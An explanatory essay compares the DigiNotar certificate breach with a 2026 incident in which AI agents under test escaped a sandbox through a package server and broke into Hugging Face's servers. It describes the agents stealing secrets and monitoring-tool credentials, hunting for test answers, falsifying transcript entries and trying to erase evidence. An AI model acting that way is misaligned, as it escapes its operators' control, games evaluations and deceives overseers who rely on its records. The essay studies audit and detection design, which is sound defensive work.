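The intruder didn't cause all the gaps. DigiNotar had no records of when staff used the smartcards to activate keys, except for a report that one card had stayed in a vault throughout. For some of the other keys, the investigators had to infer activity from log entries about automatically signed lists of revoked certificates. According to iTnews' *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security*, Fox-IT had already found in its interim investigation that the company lacked basic logging. The investigators also didn't secure the backup tapes, about 40 workstations or most of the machines at DigiNotar's second site, at the request of the Dutch interior ministry.

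### How DigiNotar and outsiders noticed

DigiNotar itself discovered the first fraudulent certificates on 19 July, when an automated reconciliation test found that the certificates the company had issued did not match the administrative records in its back office. The test had not been working until staff restored it that day, nine days after the first fraudulent certificate was issued.

A trust boundary probably did not protect the back-office records. They were in the office network, where the intruder had compromised systems in June. They may have been useful only because the intruder had not changed them.

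DigiNotar revoked the fraudulent certificates it could find, hired an outside security firm and believed by the end of July that it had contained the breach. But it had missed a certificate valid for Google's websites. Attackers used this certificate to intercept traffic, almost entirely in Iran.

On 28 August, a Gmail user posted a warning from the Chrome browser on a Google support forum. Chrome ran an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites, and this certificate had failed it. The German and Dutch governments' computer emergency teams passed the news on, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August, seven weeks after the first fraudulent certificate was issued.

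DigiNotar's records helped show the scale of the attack. Many browsers check with the issuer whether a certificate is still valid, and DigiNotar had logged these requests. Requests about the Google certificate came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The address count is only a rough guide to the number of victims, since several people can share an address and some older browsers never make this check.

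On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar began answering such requests by reporting a certificate as revoked unless its serial number was in the back-office records. This dealt with unknown fraudulent certificates that had new serial numbers, but a near-duplicate with a genuine number would presumably have passed.

*Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises DigiNotar for not promptly telling customers or authorities about the attack. Outsiders who might have looked for misuse in July had no reason to. Certificate Transparency's public logs are meant to close this gap.

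### Two companies investigate the same breach

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its production network. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's own anomaly detection had flagged the intrusion. The company then reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, but it did not know which model was responsible.

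The attackers were agents that OpenAI was testing. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI says it was measuring their hacking skills in an environment intended to have no open internet access, with some safeguards switched off. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

Artifactory, the component that failed, was a program that supplied the agents with software packages. It enforced a simple rule that the agents could get packages but not reach the open internet. It did not compare each action with a detailed policy, so it only partly resembles the shop's gateway.

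Once the agents got past it, they could use login credentials that other people had accidentally left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator access to one cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the breach at first. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in its network. That activity was not part of the attack on Hugging Face, but investigating it led staff to files that agents had stored on another company's platform.

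These files contained Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. It had also found OpenAI's Artifactory address and the same storage account. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports.

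The two companies identified the attacker by comparing records they had kept separately. Hugging Face knew what had happened but not who was responsible, while OpenAI had the agents' own records but had not recognised the attack. Separate ownership alone didn't protect these records, because the agents had broken into parts of both networks. The reports don't establish whether the matching evidence was out of the agents' reach or they left it alone.

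From its records, Hugging Face could see the agents' commands but had to guess at their purpose. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's records included the agents' written reasoning, and outside researchers who read it concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored.

### Earlier alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June, the monitoring tool detected an agent scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it.

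On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory crashed it. Staff investigated the outage the next day and found that someone had gained administrator control. They took Artifactory offline, rebuilt it without the login the agents had shared, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI's timeline lists no further alert until 19 July, almost a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

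Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's detection worked at least once, producing an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, but the people who received it let the test continue. Making the audit verifier independent would not fix this problem if nobody had to act on its findings.

OpenAI has since introduced a stricter rule under which staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. After studying how these agents had behaved, OpenAI also made its own estimate that its new monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

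### Keys within reach of the gateway

The agents first gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June, and on 13 July they stole the key it used to sign administrator tokens. Six days later, agents running on a different model in a separate test found key material from the earlier attack in a part of Artifactory's storage that anyone on the network could read. They used it to make a new administrator token.

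From there, the agents reached a service that stored secrets for OpenAI's research systems. They read 956 secrets, including Artifactory's master keys and credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

The monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC that day, the agents read the secrets at 14:43, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. The tool was therefore separate enough from Artifactory to detect the activity, but anyone who broke into the secrets service could also obtain the tool's credentials, which is a shared cause of the kind discussed earlier. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials or interfered with the tool. If the agents had stolen them before the alert, they might have been able to interfere with it, depending on what the credentials allowed.

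OpenAI doesn't say where it kept Artifactory's activity logs, so it is unclear whether an Artifactory administrator could have altered or deleted them. Usable records evidently survived, because OpenAI gives the times of many events in Artifactory to the minute.

### What the outside investigators could check

Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined OpenAI's records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work on OpenAI's premises. The researchers took no payment, but they estimated that the free access to OpenAI's models they used was worth about $400,000.

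The researchers worked mainly from a copy of an improvised message board, on which about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory, and from about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI held both sources. The researchers could request more data but couldn't retrieve it themselves, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They state that the report indicates any removal that was important to their conclusions.

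OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they raised concerns about completeness, it supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, including some from the first set. The researchers estimate that the final set covers slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the rest is missing because resetting an agent's working environment also erased recent entries from its transcript.

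About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, so some found a way to run one command while appearing to run another. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL" but returned "SPOOFTEST". The researchers found only small experiments like this, but acknowledge that they could have missed more careful falsifications.

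OpenAI gives a different account, stating that none of the manipulation attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Those graders and monitors may have used a different log from the one the researchers received, or OpenAI may mean that the log accurately recorded the output it was given, even though that output was false.

Some agents also tried to erase evidence of what they had done. They could change log files in their own working environment, but OpenAI kept the transcripts elsewhere, and the researchers found no agent that had succeeded in editing its transcript afterwards. This matches what cryptographers expect of a well-protected log, in which an attacker can falsify new entries but not old ones. It is the clearest sign in either incident that keeping a record outside the attacker's reach helped protect it.

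The investigation, however, covered events only up to 13 July. By 19 July, the agents had much more access to OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July. The researchers consider it unlikely that agents had altered the board significantly, but can't rule it out.

The researchers also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of their analysis, because the transcripts were too long for three people to read. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The researchers noticed that it often took the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious code change under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers found no sign that the model had lied to them, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had. An auditor who uses the same model as the agents under review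 has the same problem as a shop that lets one copy of a model approve another's refunds.

### How much the incidents can prove

The records differed in how exposed they were to the attacker:

| Record or check | Could the attacker reach it? | What it revealed |
|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar's issuing logs | Yes, and investigators found tampering | Inconclusive traces |
| DigiNotar's back-office records | Possibly, since the intruder was in the same network segment | The first fraudulent certificates |
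| Chrome's check on Google certificates | No, it ran on users' own devices | The certificate that DigiNotar had missed |
| Hugging Face's security records | Unknown | The intrusion and the commands used |
| OpenAI's monitoring tool | Agents obtained its sensor credentials after the alert | Suspicious activity inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agent transcripts | Agents falsified some new entries, but researchers found no later changes | The agents' actions and reasoning |
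| Artifactory message board | Yes, by 19 July | Coordination between agents |

DigiNotar is good evidence that logs on a compromised machine can't show that nothing else happened. After the 2026 breach, OpenAI found no evidence that other systems had run a software image that its agents had replaced, and Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. How reliable these findings are depends on whether the agents could have altered the records behind them, which neither company explains. Hugging Face also checked its software packages directly, which is stronger evidence than a log without suspicious entries.

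Neither incident involved a system known to keep policy authoring, enforcement and audit in separate trust boundaries. DigiNotar kept its approvers separate from its issuing software, but didn't separate its logs from that software. OpenAI had a monitoring tool separate from Artifactory, but didn't say in its report who could change the rules that Artifactory enforced. The incidents therefore can't show how much damage full separation would have prevented.

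Known incidents are also an unrepresentative sample, because someone had to discover them. DigiNotar's intruder used a fraudulent certificate for Google, and Google's own browser ran an extra check on it. The intruder had also tested a fraudulent Yahoo certificate, and a quieter attack using that certificate might have lasted longer. The agents at Hugging Face performed thousands of actions within a few days, which probably made them easier to notice than a patient human attacker.

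An example with invented figures shows how this distorts the evidence. Suppose 100 companies suffer a breach, and an outsider holds an independent record for 50 of them. If 80% of those breaches come to light, but only 20% of the others do, the public learns of 40 breaches with an independent record and 10 without one. Anyone who studied only the known cases would conclude that 80% of breaches leave an independent record, when the true figure is 50%. They also couldn't calculate how much such records improve the chance of discovery, because they wouldn't know about the 50 hidden breaches.

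The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents of agents misbehaving at the major AI companies. METR wants the companies to log such incidents routinely and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' findings. This would add less dramatic cases to the public record, but only those that somebody had detected. To estimate how many violations it misses, a company could plant some, such as unlogged refunds in the shop's case, and count how many its audit verifier finds.
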